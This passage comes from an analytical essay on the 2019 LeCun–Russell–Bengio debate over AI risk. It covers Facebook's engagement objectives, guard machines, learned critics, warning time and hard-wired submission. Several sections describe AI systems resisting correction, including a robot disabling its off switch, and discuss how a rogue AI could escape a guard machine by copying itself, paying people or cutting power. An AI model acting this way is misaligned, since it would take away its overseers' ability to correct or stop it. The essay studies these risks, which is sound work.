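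Facebook's handling of clicks partly supports LeCun. The company repaired one proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, by adding another. El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained in *News Feed FYI*, a Facebook announcement, that headlines withholding information attracted many clicks, which moved the posts up the feed. But in a survey, users said that 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read on. Facebook began to count whether people stayed on an article or came straight back, and how many of them liked or discussed it. It also kept clicks in the formula. Facebook's *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016) describes a ranking based partly on how likely a user is to click on an article and then spend time reading it.

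LeCun's date for the other change also fits later testimony. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a deposition that time spent had been a major company goal until some time in 2017 (Lee, 2026, *That's not what we're trying to do*). In court, a lawyer produced an email, dated to 2016 by Good Morning America, in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by 12% over three years. When Facebook changed its feed in January 2018 to encourage interaction between people, he expected them to spend less time there (Fortune, 2018).

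Instagram, which Meta also owns, still used time as a measure. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said in a 2022 performance review that his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, as measured partly by time, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. An internal presentation from May 2020 used arrows to show fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. A judge cited it in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and found that Meta had designed features to maximize engagement and time spent, particularly by teenagers.

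Zuckerberg said the company deliberately moved from time goals to usefulness, on the assumption that people use valuable things more. The Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that he was responding to internal documents that seemed to contradict his earlier statement to Congress. LeCun's statement about Facebook could still be accurate, since Instagram is a different app and a manager's goal is not the formula that ranks posts. But Russell was right to suspect that the replacement objectives would have faults too. An internal Instagram document from June 2019, a few months before the thread, reported that 26% of the people the app recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The judge found that Meta's systems made such recommendations when they predicted engagement.

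### How long the repair took

LeCun said in the thread that objectives must be quick to change when problems surface. Facebook's history is a fair test of this. According to Lee, lawyers confronted Zuckerberg with messages dating back to 2008 about "problematic" and addictive use. The company moved away from goals for time spent about nine years later, and courts imposed limits about nine years after that.

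In August 2026 the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay $567 million and to restrict users under 18 to 90 hours a month (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The order covers only that state, and Meta said it would appeal. Biedscheid left recommendation algorithms, autoplay and infinite scroll alone because Meta's competitors use them too. According to the New Mexico radio station KANW (2026), he also said he couldn't order changes to the algorithm because of the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, a law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Tech Policy Press quotes his view that regulating such industry-wide features requires action by lawmakers or the executive.

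Later that month Meta agreed to a settlement with 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). According to Meta, teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day that they can turn off only with a parent's permission. Scientific American reports that Meta will pay $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar measures and match the payment.

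These changes support LeCun's view that law can change what a corporation does. A federal judge in California went further than Biedscheid and let the state restrict "addictive" feeds for minors, according to *US social media orders on Meta, Google, TikTok augur trouble* (Swift, 2026). But LeCun's account in the thread left out competition. A company that corrects its objective when its rivals don't may lose users to them, so it has a reason to wait even when it knows how to make the correction.

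People may also disagree about whether there is anything to repair. Russell compared the damage from a misaligned system to an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Governments can measure and tax air pollution, but he thought it would be much harder to put a price on the manipulation of people's preferences and beliefs. Seven years later, Biedscheid likened Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. Yet Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features harm children most, because the combination matters more than any one of them. Zuckerberg maintains that research hasn't proved that social media harms mental health.

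Russell therefore wanted systems that leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them. He also advised against building systems that deal with people using fixed-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A feed rewarded for clicks can earn the same reward by finding articles a reader likes or by changing the reader into somebody who clicks more. Following his advice would avoid some of the harm that is hardest to measure afterwards, but it might also make the product less profitable, and Russell didn't explain in the thread why a company would accept that.

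### Fossil-fuel companies

LeCun expected mistakes with AI, as with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts. But he did not think people would create an existential threat by accident, since such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

Russell answered with climate change, which many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. In his account, nobody founded an oil company to endanger humanity, but people created the corporation to maximize a fixed objective. Fossil-fuel corporations became so powerful that they began planning for global warming five decades ago and outwitted the rest of the human race, losing the academic argument but winning in the real world. Russell had just been to a scientific meeting on climate control, where the consensus was that even developing ways to block sunlight was too dangerous, because participants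 feared the companies would use the existence of such systems as leverage to keep burning carbon.

If climate change is an existential threat, it refutes LeCun's claim, because it is a by-product of something people built for another purpose. It is a looser analogy for AI, because an oil company employs people with many aims and sells something that billions of people want, so part of the problem would remain even if the company's objective changed. Russell also gave no documents in the thread to support his history of the industry.

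The political campaign is the part of the example most relevant to LeCun's case. Facebook's engineers could reset the feed because it couldn't resist them, but a government that wants to tax carbon has to overcome companies with the money and the motive to stop it. A machine that could plan and persuade would be more like the oil company than the feed, because it could also resist correction. LeCun replied only in general terms that society shapes behaviour through incentives, regulations and laws, and has to modify them when loopholes appear. He didn't discuss offenders that can influence the people who write the rules.

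### Machines that police machines

One of LeCun's two fallbacks, in case people couldn't correct a system themselves, was his specialized machine for neutralizing a rogue one. He presented it as one of a series of escalating measures to use if the safeguards in the objective failed. Russell found Zador's version, the armed protector robots, "frankly terrifying" and joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve.

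LeCun's idea has some appeal because a narrow job is easier to specify and test than a broad one. His claim that the specialist always wins is plausible in a fixed contest such as chess, but a rogue machine could choose the contest. It might copy itself to other computers, pay people to help it or cut off the guard's power, and a guard that could handle all of these wouldn't be very specialized. Somebody would also have to make sure beforehand that the rogue didn't have far more computing power than the guard.

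The guard needs an objective too, including a test for which machines are rogue. Suppose that one machine in 10,000 is rogue, and that the guard catches every rogue but wrongly flags 1% of harmless machines. It will stop about 100 harmless machines for each rogue one. Even if the guard has authority only over AI systems, as LeCun proposed, these errors would still hurt people who depend on the machines and create a temptation to make the guard more lenient.

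### A second AI that sets the objective

Bengio thought it hard to rule out that future AI systems might surpass people in ways that would prevent people from giving them safe objectives. LeCun replied with his other fallback, writing that if people could build such systems, they could also build similarly powerful ones to set the objectives. He compared the objective-setting systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN).

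A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes, say, fake photographs of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and fake photographs and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to make fakes that the discriminator classifies as real. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to improve too. The discriminator in effect supplies the generator's objective, so no programmer has to write down what makes a face look real. LeCun suggested that a second AI could do the same for good behaviour.

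Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased, as do the critics in actor-critic learning. In this method, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect. He pointed out that the critic serves only as a baseline for judging the actual rewards. Suppose the critic expects a reward of 5, and one action earns 7 while another earns 4. The actor gets credit of +2 for the first and −1 for the second. If the critic is biased and expects 6, the credits become +1 and −2, but the first action is still ahead by 3. The bias does little harm because the actual rewards determine which action is better.

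An error by the critic can do a great deal of harm when the critic's score is the objective. Suppose a machine has 1,000 possible plans. 999 are harmless, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the critic scores them all correctly. The last is disastrous, with a true value of −100, but the critic's training included nothing like it, and the critic gives it 12. The machine examines some of the plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

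| Plans examined | Chance of choosing the disaster | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10% | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −100 |

The critic is right about 99.9% of the plans in every row. A machine that examines ten plans does better than one that picks at random, so its makers have reason to let it search further. But examining more plans also makes it more likely to find one that the critic wrongly scores highly. At a hundred plans the machine does harm on average, and at a thousand it is certain to choose the disastrous one.

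Bengio also noted that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work. If the discriminator rates one picture as slightly more likely to be real than all the others, the generator scores highest by producing that picture every time, unless its objective also rewards variety.

People could correct the critic's score after a disaster, but the correction would come too late to prevent that disaster. LeCun could have replied that the discriminator in a GAN also keeps learning, so it would soon recognize the repeated picture as a fake. This works for a GAN because a bad fake hurts nobody and the discriminator has a supply of real photographs to learn from. Nobody has a comparable collection of certified good behaviour by superhuman machines. If the critic has five such errors, and people find each one only when the machine acts on it, a machine that examines every plan will cause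 five disasters before the critic is right.

The trainable part that LeCun wanted in the objective has the same problem, because it too would be learned from a limited number of examples. LeCun didn't answer Bengio's point in the thread. Bengio said that he wasn't afraid of research challenges but that there was much more research to do, and he didn't treat the problem as proof that the approach would fail.

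### Would there be time to react?

Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed what he thought he and Russell might agree on:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objective functions must therefore be updatable.
- People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children.

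He thought the remaining disagreement might be about the risk of accidentally building a system that has a bad objective nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity's existence.

The list is sensible, but an objective that can be modified can still cause a catastrophe if the damage happens faster than people can correct it. Bengio raised this in the last comment of the archived thread. He agreed with LeCun, but was concerned about the gradual increase in the power of some agents, which were then mostly large companies and governments and might later include AI systems. When the agents were only weak humans, the harm from a bad law or a misaligned objective was limited and local. More intelligent agents find it easier to exploit the gap between the objective and what people want, and more powerful ones do more damage when they exploit it, potentially to the whole of society.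 People then have little time or warning to react.

Suppose people need six months to notice and correct a fault. If the damage doubles every two months, it will be eight times as large when they finish. If it doubles every week, it will be about 67 million times as large, or, more likely, everything that could be damaged will already have been destroyed. The same repair process can therefore be adequate for one system and useless for another, even if anybody can edit both systems' objectives.

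LeCun could have replied that better AI might also help people find faults faster, and that if power really does increase gradually, they can practise on weaker systems first. Facebook's record is somewhat reassuring, because society survived the mistakes and the company did change its targets. But the feed could only rank posts, and repairing it still took most of a decade. LeCun's argument depends on later repairs being much faster or later mistakes being about as survivable, and he gave no reason in the thread to expect either.

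## Can safety work wait until the dangerous design is known?

LeCun's broader answer to worries about warning time was that it was too early to have the argument. He said this in the 2019 thread and has repeated it since with different comparisons. If he is right, most of the disputes about off switches and objectives can wait, because researchers will resolve them faster and better once they have a real machine to study.

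### The argument from 2019 to 2024

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun compared the dispute to one about the sex of angels, a proverbial debate that no evidence can settle. Russell called one of LeCun's arguments, apparently this one, very weak. LeCun replied that the systems of the day were trained in advance to optimize an objective and then did their task without regard to it, so they could not depart from what they had learned. He said some programs did invent new strategies in games and simple simulations, but they learned too inefficiently to do the same in the real world.

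In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, LeCun told Tegmark on Twitter that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He wrote that people would make AI safe by gradual refinement, and that getting it slightly wrong might hurt some people but wouldn't wipe out humanity. Until there was a "semi credible design", he thought the discussion was as pointless as debating the sex of angels. At worst, he wrote, nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe, and then "we won't deploy them".

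The same month, LeCun argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI known for predicting that superhuman machines will kill everyone. He accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering and cited corporate law as evidence that people can govern entities more capable than themselves.

LeCun also discussed the pause with Ng in an online conversation, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. LeCun had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. But he thought it premature to discuss how to make such machines safe until somebody had a blueprint with at least a chance of getting there. He compared it to designing seat belts for a car that doesn't exist. Both men opposed the pause. Ng thought it would hold back valuable uses of AI in education and health care. LeCun called it a new wave of obscurantism and compared it to the Ottoman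 Empire's ban on the printing press, which in his view turned a leading centre of mathematics and science into an intellectual backwater.

Later that year he told TIME that nobody had begun to solve the complicated engineering problem of making a superintelligent system safe, because nobody had a good design for one. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote of the urgent need to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun answered on X that researchers first needed the beginning of a hint of a design for something "smarter than a house cat". He says a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason, and that it can plan.

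LeCun set a different threshold for starting safety work nearly every time he discussed it. In 2019 it was a design for an autonomous machine with real intelligence, in 2023 a design for one with a chance of reaching human level, and in 2024 a design for one smarter than a cat. He could consistently believe that nobody had a design for any of these, but anyone planning to wait needs to know which threshold applies. A program that pursues goals on the internet but can't find its way around a kitchen might meet the 2019 threshold and not the 2024 one. LeCun didn't explain in any of these statements how people would recognize a credible design, or who would decide when to start.

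### Four premises

LeCun made these points in comments and interviews and never set them out as a formal argument. Put together, they amount to four premises.

| Premise | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The dangerous system will use an architecture that nobody has yet | Makes safety work on today's systems irrelevant to it |
| Useful safety work needs that architecture | Rules out general work that would fit any design |
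| The system will arrive gradually and visibly | Leaves time to do the work once the design appears |
| Nobody will deploy it while it is unsafe | Protects people if that time runs out |

If the machine's architecture is unknown and useful safety work depends on it, starting now is futile, but that doesn't make waiting safe. Someone who accepts both claims and also expects the machine to arrive suddenly, or expects some company to release it whatever the danger, has a strong reason to want people to stop building it, since nobody can prepare for it. LeCun thinks people should carry on, so his argument also depends on the machine arriving gradually and its builders showing restraint.

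### Will it run on something new?

LeCun told Ng why he expected a new architecture. Language models were trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet in 2023 there were no fully self-driving cars, and no robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. He concluded that machines were missing something big about how people and animals learn, and that larger language models wouldn't supply it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he still ruled out reaching human-level AI just by scaling up language models.

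In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio answers questions from an imagined sceptic, several of which closely resemble LeCun's arguments. Bengio agrees that AI systems lack fundamental pieces, and his concern doesn't depend on scaling being enough. But he thinks the missing pieces may be added to existing systems. His working hypothesis is that developers will train the current kind of network in "system 2" abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. The result would still be a big neural network trained with some objective function, a kind of system researchers already have a lot of experience with.

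A year later, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024) made the guess more concrete, suggesting that the breakthrough would combine the knowledge and language skills of GPT-4 with the planning ability of AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. Developers have since moved in that direction by rewarding language models for solving problems and completing tasks, though how far this has made LeCun's premise outdated depends on what those models can now do.

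If Bengio's hypothesis is right, the architecture could require a breakthrough and still be similar enough to current systems for today's safety work to carry over. For LeCun's premise to hold, the breakthrough would therefore have to change the systems so much that what people learn about controlling current ones is no use for the new ones.

Bengio writes in the FAQ that he "used to think exactly like this". After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. LeCun told TIME that the success of language models had surprised people in the field, including him, but that they were an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. Bengio's change of mind suggests that experts, including him, are poor at judging how far away the remaining pieces are. It doesn't establish that those pieces will arrive soon, since one surprise doesn't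 show that another is coming.

A language model can write a convincing email even though it may understand the physical world less well than a house cat does. Bengio argues that an AI that had mastered language but not robotics could still do great harm by manipulating people or paying them to act for it, and that criminals might do well-paid jobs without knowing that their employer was a machine. The comparison with a cat shows that a system lacks some abilities, but this matters for safety only if the system would need them to be dangerous. LeCun could answer that it would need memory and planning. A system without them might help a criminal, but it could hardly keep up a campaign of its own against people who were trying to stop it.

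LeCun told Ng that future systems would use a different blueprint and that new ideas would make them much more controllable. But if nobody can judge how to make a machine safe before seeing its design, nobody can know that it will be easier to control. Not knowing the architecture is as much a reason to fear that the next machines will be harder to control as to hope that they will be easier.

### Work that fits any design

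Russell replied in the thread that safety work can begin before the dangerous design is known. He said the objection from Steve Omohundro, an early theorist of instrumental goals, and others applies to any system that operates by optimizing a fixed, known objective, an approach he called the "standard model" of AI. He argued that the danger grows as such systems get better at achieving their objectives, and that we can recognize this without knowing how they will improve. He therefore proposed that people stop building AI this way.

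The coffee robot shows what he meant. The calculation that showed it was better to disable the off switch used only the value of the coffee and the chance of shutdown, so the result would be the same whether the robot ran on a neural network or on something nobody has thought of.

LeCun's answer that no current system was autonomous has some force. Photo-labelling software learns by minimizing its errors, but once it is running, it doesn't try to keep its error rate down, for example by influencing which photographs it receives. Russell's argument applies to machines that choose actions to achieve an objective, yet he had counted photo-labelling software among his examples of the standard model. However, LeCun was describing the systems of 2019, while Russell was talking about what would happen if they improved. The autonomous machine that LeCun said nobody could yet design was one "driven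 by an objective", which is the kind Russell was worried about.

So some useful safety work can begin before the architecture is known, though Russell didn't show how much. The Berkeley off-switch game is a fair indication of the limits. Its result holds for any architecture, provided the robot's purpose is the human's good, but building a robot with that purpose may well require knowing the architecture.

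LeCun has himself done safety work on machines that don't exist yet. He told TIME that his proposal to hard-wire a machine's objectives came after years of thinking about how to make such systems safe. He could say that this isn't premature because he has at least the outline of a design in mind. But then safety work on that design doesn't have to wait, and other researchers have as much reason as he does to examine whether its safeguards would work.

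Much of what Bengio wants to start early is policy rather than engineering. He concedes that it is difficult to regulate something that doesn't exist yet, but he gives precedents. People made proposals for controlling atomic power in the 1910s, decades before anyone built a reactor. International rules on biological agents apply regardless of the exact pathogen. He argues that governments could likewise license, audit and monitor developers, require reports, and test what their systems can do, all without knowing the architecture.

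He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to control while it is new and nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to control once the harm is clear. Acting early risks regulating the wrong thing, while waiting risks letting so many people come to depend on the technology that it can't be changed. Ng stressed the danger of acting early, and called it terrible innovation policy for governments to slow down a technology that they don't fully understand. Bengio answers a similar objection by recommending laws that set out principles and let the regulator adapt, as he says American law does for aviation.

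Ng gives the best evidence for LeCun's premise in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He points out that models trained to follow instructions, such as ChatGPT, were much less toxic than the plain text predictors before them. Researchers made that progress by working on real models, and it is hard to see how they could have made it from first principles in 2010. But nobody thought those models were the final design, so if the researchers had waited for a blueprint of human-level AI, they would never have started this work.

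Ng then said that doubling down on safety would be more constructive than a pause, and LeCun agreed. Soon afterwards, LeCun called discussion of the safety of human-level systems premature. These positions are consistent if safety work on present models is useful only for those models. Whether it would also be useful for later systems depends on how different the next architecture turns out to be.

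### Three years' warning for ten years' work

When an audience member asked Ng and LeCun what would justify a pause, LeCun said that harm was very difficult to identify before it occurred. He said that if a small trial revealed real harm, the makers should stop deploying that product and correct it, as people had gradually done with cars. He saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies.

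Ng also compared AI with the kinds of genetic research for which scientists agreed on containment measures at the 1975 Asilomar conference. He thought the scientists were right, because even the most powerful government can't shut off an escaped pathogen. But governments can make companies shut down their servers, which he considered a strong defence against harmful AI.

Some people who take the danger seriously expect to see it coming. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robots, partly because they can affect the physical world directly, but in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) he expects any new security risks to be visible long before they arrive. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who joked that merely annoying machines would come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then belligerent ones somewhat short of superintelligence,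 and only then belligerent superintelligent ones.

Waiting for the dangerous design is safe only if the time between its appearance and its possible deployment is at least as long as the research needed to make it safe. Suppose a credible design appears three years before anybody can deploy it, and making it safe takes ten years of research. Researchers who wait for the design will finish seven years after it can be deployed.

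Researchers who wait for the design will be seven years late whether it appears in 2030 or in 2070. Ng and LeCun both stressed that human-level AI was decades away, but a later arrival doesn't lengthen the warning, so the extra decades help only if researchers use them for safety work.

A defender of waiting can object that the ten-year estimate is too high. Researchers who don't know the design may spend most of a decade on machines that nobody ever builds. With a real one to test, they might do the useful part in three years, and more money and talent would arrive once everybody could see the problem. In that case waiting would cause no shortfall. This objection is reasonable, and nobody knows the true figures, but it works only if nearly all of the useful work depends on knowing the design. If researchers could do even four of the ten years' work without the design, starting early would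 cut the shortfall from seven years to three.

The argument for waiting also works better for research than for institutions. Bengio says the most important reason not to wait is that nobody knows when human-level AI will emerge, while laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. Hiring more engineers would not speed up a treaty. Meta was slow to move away from its goals for how much time users spent on its platforms, though the change didn't depend on any scientific discovery.

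The three years could be too generous. Bengio writes that if an AI system matched the best human AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it around the clock. They might then get from human-level to far superhuman systems in months. In the earlier FAQ he was more worried that somebody would find a better algorithm, apply it to the data and computing power already available, and get a sudden, major jump in intelligence. In either case Brooks's grumpy machines would still come first, but people might have only a few months to learn from them.

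On Twitter, LeCun called a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump of this kind, "utterly impossible". One critic of his exchange with Yudkowsky agreed that the most extreme versions were very unlikely, but put the chance of a takeoff lasting months at more than 10%. LeCun's confidence is hard to reconcile with his admission that language models had surprised him, even though they came out of his own field and their progress was highly visible, with most of the underlying ideas published.

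Ng's point about servers holds for a system that runs only on a company's own computers, but not for a model that anybody can download. Meta began giving its models away in 2023, and LeCun defended the policy to TIME, saying that earlier open models hadn't led to the mass disinformation or lethal pathogens that people feared. Bengio points out that nobody can fix an open system after its release when someone finds a new weakness. A government that wanted to withdraw one would have to find every copy.

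The FAQ, drawing on an overview by Oliver Sourbut, lists other obstacles to shutting down an AI system. The system might gain power too quickly or imperceptibly for anyone to react in time, or it might copy itself. People who depend on its services might also resist turning it off.

LeCun accepts that some people may get hurt along the way. TIME's editors added a note to his remarks on airliner safety, saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. After each of those crashes, investigators could find the cause and engineers could change the next aircraft. Likewise, gradual refinement works for AI only if the early failures are small enough for people to learn from them.

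### Who would hold back?

If the research isn't finished in time, safety depends on people not deploying an unsafe system, and LeCun has given an assurance that they won't. Some critics took his comments on Twitter to mean that there was no risk, because at worst an unsafe machine would stay in the laboratory. Others read him as predicting that people would see the danger and stop, and asked how much warning there would be and how reliably a company such as Meta would give up a product it couldn't make safe.

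The imagined sceptic in the FAQ makes the same point as LeCun: "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Bengio replies that people are sometimes greedy or malicious, or believe very false things, and may not realize that what they are building is unsafe. They may also know about a risk and take it anyway. His example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The experts were taking that risk on behalf of everyone else on Earth, even if a defender of waiting could argue that they judged it correctly, since the atmosphere didn't ignite.

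Bengio had already said in 2019 that one careless or power-hungry person might be enough. That is a problem for any argument that assumes nobody will do something dangerous. If 20 organizations can build the dangerous system, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding it back until it is safe, there is a 64% chance that at least one releases it too early. Even if each were 99% reliable, the chance would be 18%.

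LeCun could reply that 20 is too many. Bengio himself expects rising computing costs to leave very few organizations able to train the most advanced systems, and a few companies are easier to supervise than many. Governments might also use the careful companies' machines to contain the careless company's, as LeCun suggested with his police robots. But Bengio also worries that costs may fall. In the FAQ, he asks readers how likely it is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford.

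Ng gave a reason to doubt that companies would hold back, although he was arguing for something else. He told LeCun that asking AI laboratories to slow down wasn't practical, especially with companies and countries competing to build the technology. That competition would continue when a company had a superhuman system almost ready, with much more money at stake. Ng could answer that governments and companies agree more easily to stop something after it has caused harm, which is probably true. But this would require a harm that people could survive and that was serious enough to persuade everybody.

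In 2024 Bengio added that when the risks are very uncertain, even a group of developers who mean no harm can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution. He compared AI companies with fossil-fuel producers and with drug companies in the days of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. In his view, such cases show that what is profitable is not always safe.

LeCun usually answers that law already deals with this. Yudkowsky questioned whether companies are superhuman in the way that matters. He wrote that all of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender with a spear, but he wasn't sure that together they were more brilliant in every respect than the mathematician John von Neumann. He also recalled that Garry Kasparov had won a chess game against a worldwide team led by four grandmasters.

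The analogy with companies has some merit. Designing a car or running a power grid takes many people, so a large company does it better than any individual could. But finding a loophole in a law depends more on the ability of the best mind working on the problem than on the number of people. Lawmakers have long dealt with opponents who employ very good lawyers, but they have never faced one far cleverer than the best of those lawyers. Bengio notes that governments keep patching laws as companies find the gaps, and he doubts that governments would get many chances to do this against a superintelligent system.

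LeCun also told Ng that governments should regulate products, not research and development. That fits his premise, which is about deployment, but regulating only products offers no protection if a system causes harm during development.

### What a 0.1% risk amounts to

Suppose LeCun is very probably right about all of this, with the 99.9% chance of success that Bengio mentioned in the 2019 thread. If the other 0.1% means the death of everyone, the expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million deaths. This is an average over a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everyone does.

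It doesn't take much pessimism to arrive at 0.1%. The *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives a formula for the risk if society makes no relevant changes to its rules:

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

An optimist might see a 10% chance that within ten years people will know how to build an affordable superhuman system. Someone could then cause a catastrophe either by deliberately giving it a catastrophic task or by instructing it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and the optimist might give each a 5% chance. If the optimist also sees a 90% chance that existing defences will protect people anyway, the risk of catastrophe is still about 0.1%. That share of the world's population is about 8 million people, though expected deaths would be lower because Bengio's catastrophes include the collapse of democracy and human rights as well as mass death. Even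 a very small fraction of 8 million deaths would justify some research.

A defender of waiting can object that these probabilities are guesses, and that multiplying a guess by 8 billion makes anything look urgent. Bengio admits that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk, only subjective estimates. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. Bengio trusts such figures about as much as economists' long-term forecasts and wouldn't base policy on them alone.

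He does reject the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence may be. A 5% chance is not tiny, and the loss doesn't have to be infinite. The finite loss matters more for the 0.1% case, because it allows people with different estimates of the risk to reach different conclusions. With 8 billion lives at stake, someone who honestly puts the risk at one in a trillion gets 0.008 expected deaths and can ignore it, but that doesn't justify ignoring a risk whose probability is unknown. As Bengio puts it in the FAQ, uncertain is different from unlikely, so the sensible response to a plausible danger with unclear details is to investigate it.

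A stronger answer is that the calculation measures the danger but not how much early work would reduce it. Starting now would save 800,000 lives in expectation if it removed a tenth of the risk, but none if nobody can do anything useful without knowing the architecture. The figure of 8 million deaths therefore can't refute the premise that safety work needs the design. It does mean that waiting is justified only if early research would achieve almost nothing, since removing even a thousandth of the risk would save 8,000 lives in expectation.

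Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose better AI would save a million people a year through medicine. A six-month pause would then lead to 500,000 deaths, so it would have to remove at least a sixteenth, or about 6%, of the 0.1% risk to be worth it. Ng thought human-level AI was 50 years away and couldn't see how a six-month pause, 1% of that time, would help. Six months is 10% of five years, the short end of Bengio's range. If extra time reduces the risk roughly in proportion, which is a crude assumption, the pause is worth it on Bengio's shortest timeline but not on Ng's.

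This objection is much weaker against starting safety research early, because research doesn't require anyone to withhold a medicine. Bengio thinks there are enough resources to work on safety and capabilities at the same time if the effort starts now. Ng listed more research on AI safety and more public funding for basic AI research among the constructive alternatives to a pause.

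## Can obedience be built into a machine's design?

LeCun expects engineers to work out how to make a powerful machine safe once they have its design, and he also has a safe design in mind. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and he asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. He added that evolution had given humans drives for dominance or submission, but that AI assistants would "simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

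Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* that LeCun posted this over a weekend. The objections she quotes were about people rather than machines. One critic compared his remark about hierarchy to the pseudoscience once used to justify slavery and segregation. LeCun replied that he didn't believe in any "natural hierarchical structure", and that hierarchies can exist in human societies without being preordained. Harrison Dupré thought he had contradicted himself. This dispute matters little for AI, because engineers don't need to find submissiveness in nature before trying to build it into a machine.

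The comparison with clever staff is more relevant but weak. A general can dismiss a brilliant adviser, who wants a salary, fears prison and is only somewhat smarter than the general. These constraints might not apply to a superhuman machine. LeCun answers that it wouldn't need them, because its makers would build obedience into its design rather than leave it to training or the machine's own choice.

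This hard-wired submissiveness would have to work in nearly every machine. Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist* records an interview in which LeCun said that the smartest people mostly don't want to dominate others. The interviewer replied that the people who do are the ones who end up in power. The same could happen with machines, so a single machine that sought power would be a concern even if the other 999 in 1,000 were submissive.

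### How the machine would choose what to do

LeCun described the architecture in a position paper, and says that almost all of its ideas came from other people. The machine in LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) plans in a loop:

1. A perception module turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a compact description of the current state of the world.
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
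3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a score for "discomfort" and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats the process until it settles on a cheap one.
6. The machine carries out the first action or first few actions, then looks at the world again and makes a new plan.
7. It stores the states and their costs in memory, so that it can learn from them.

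Another module, the configurator, sets up all the others for the current task. Engineers call this kind of loop model-predictive control and have used predictive models to control machines since the 1950s. The main difference is that LeCun's machine would learn its world model from experience, whereas engineers have traditionally written the equations themselves.

The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and neither training nor outside interference may change it afterwards. LeCun says this is necessary to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The second part, the critic, learns to predict how much intrinsic cost will build up later. For example, a flat battery adds intrinsic cost only when it happens. But the critic can learn that leaving the charger at 5% charge usually leads to one, so the machine doesn't have to simulate events all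 the way to the flat battery.

LeCun now calls this scheme objective-driven AI. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) contrasted it with large language models, which he considers impossible to control. He argued that a model producing one word at a time can go wrong at any word. If each word has probability *e* of being wrong, an answer of *m* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ᵐ. With a 1% chance of error per word, only 37% of 100-word answers would be right. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so it is a poor guide to models that can detect and correct their mistakes. LeCun wants machines that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" because he expects errors to accumulate as a model writes.

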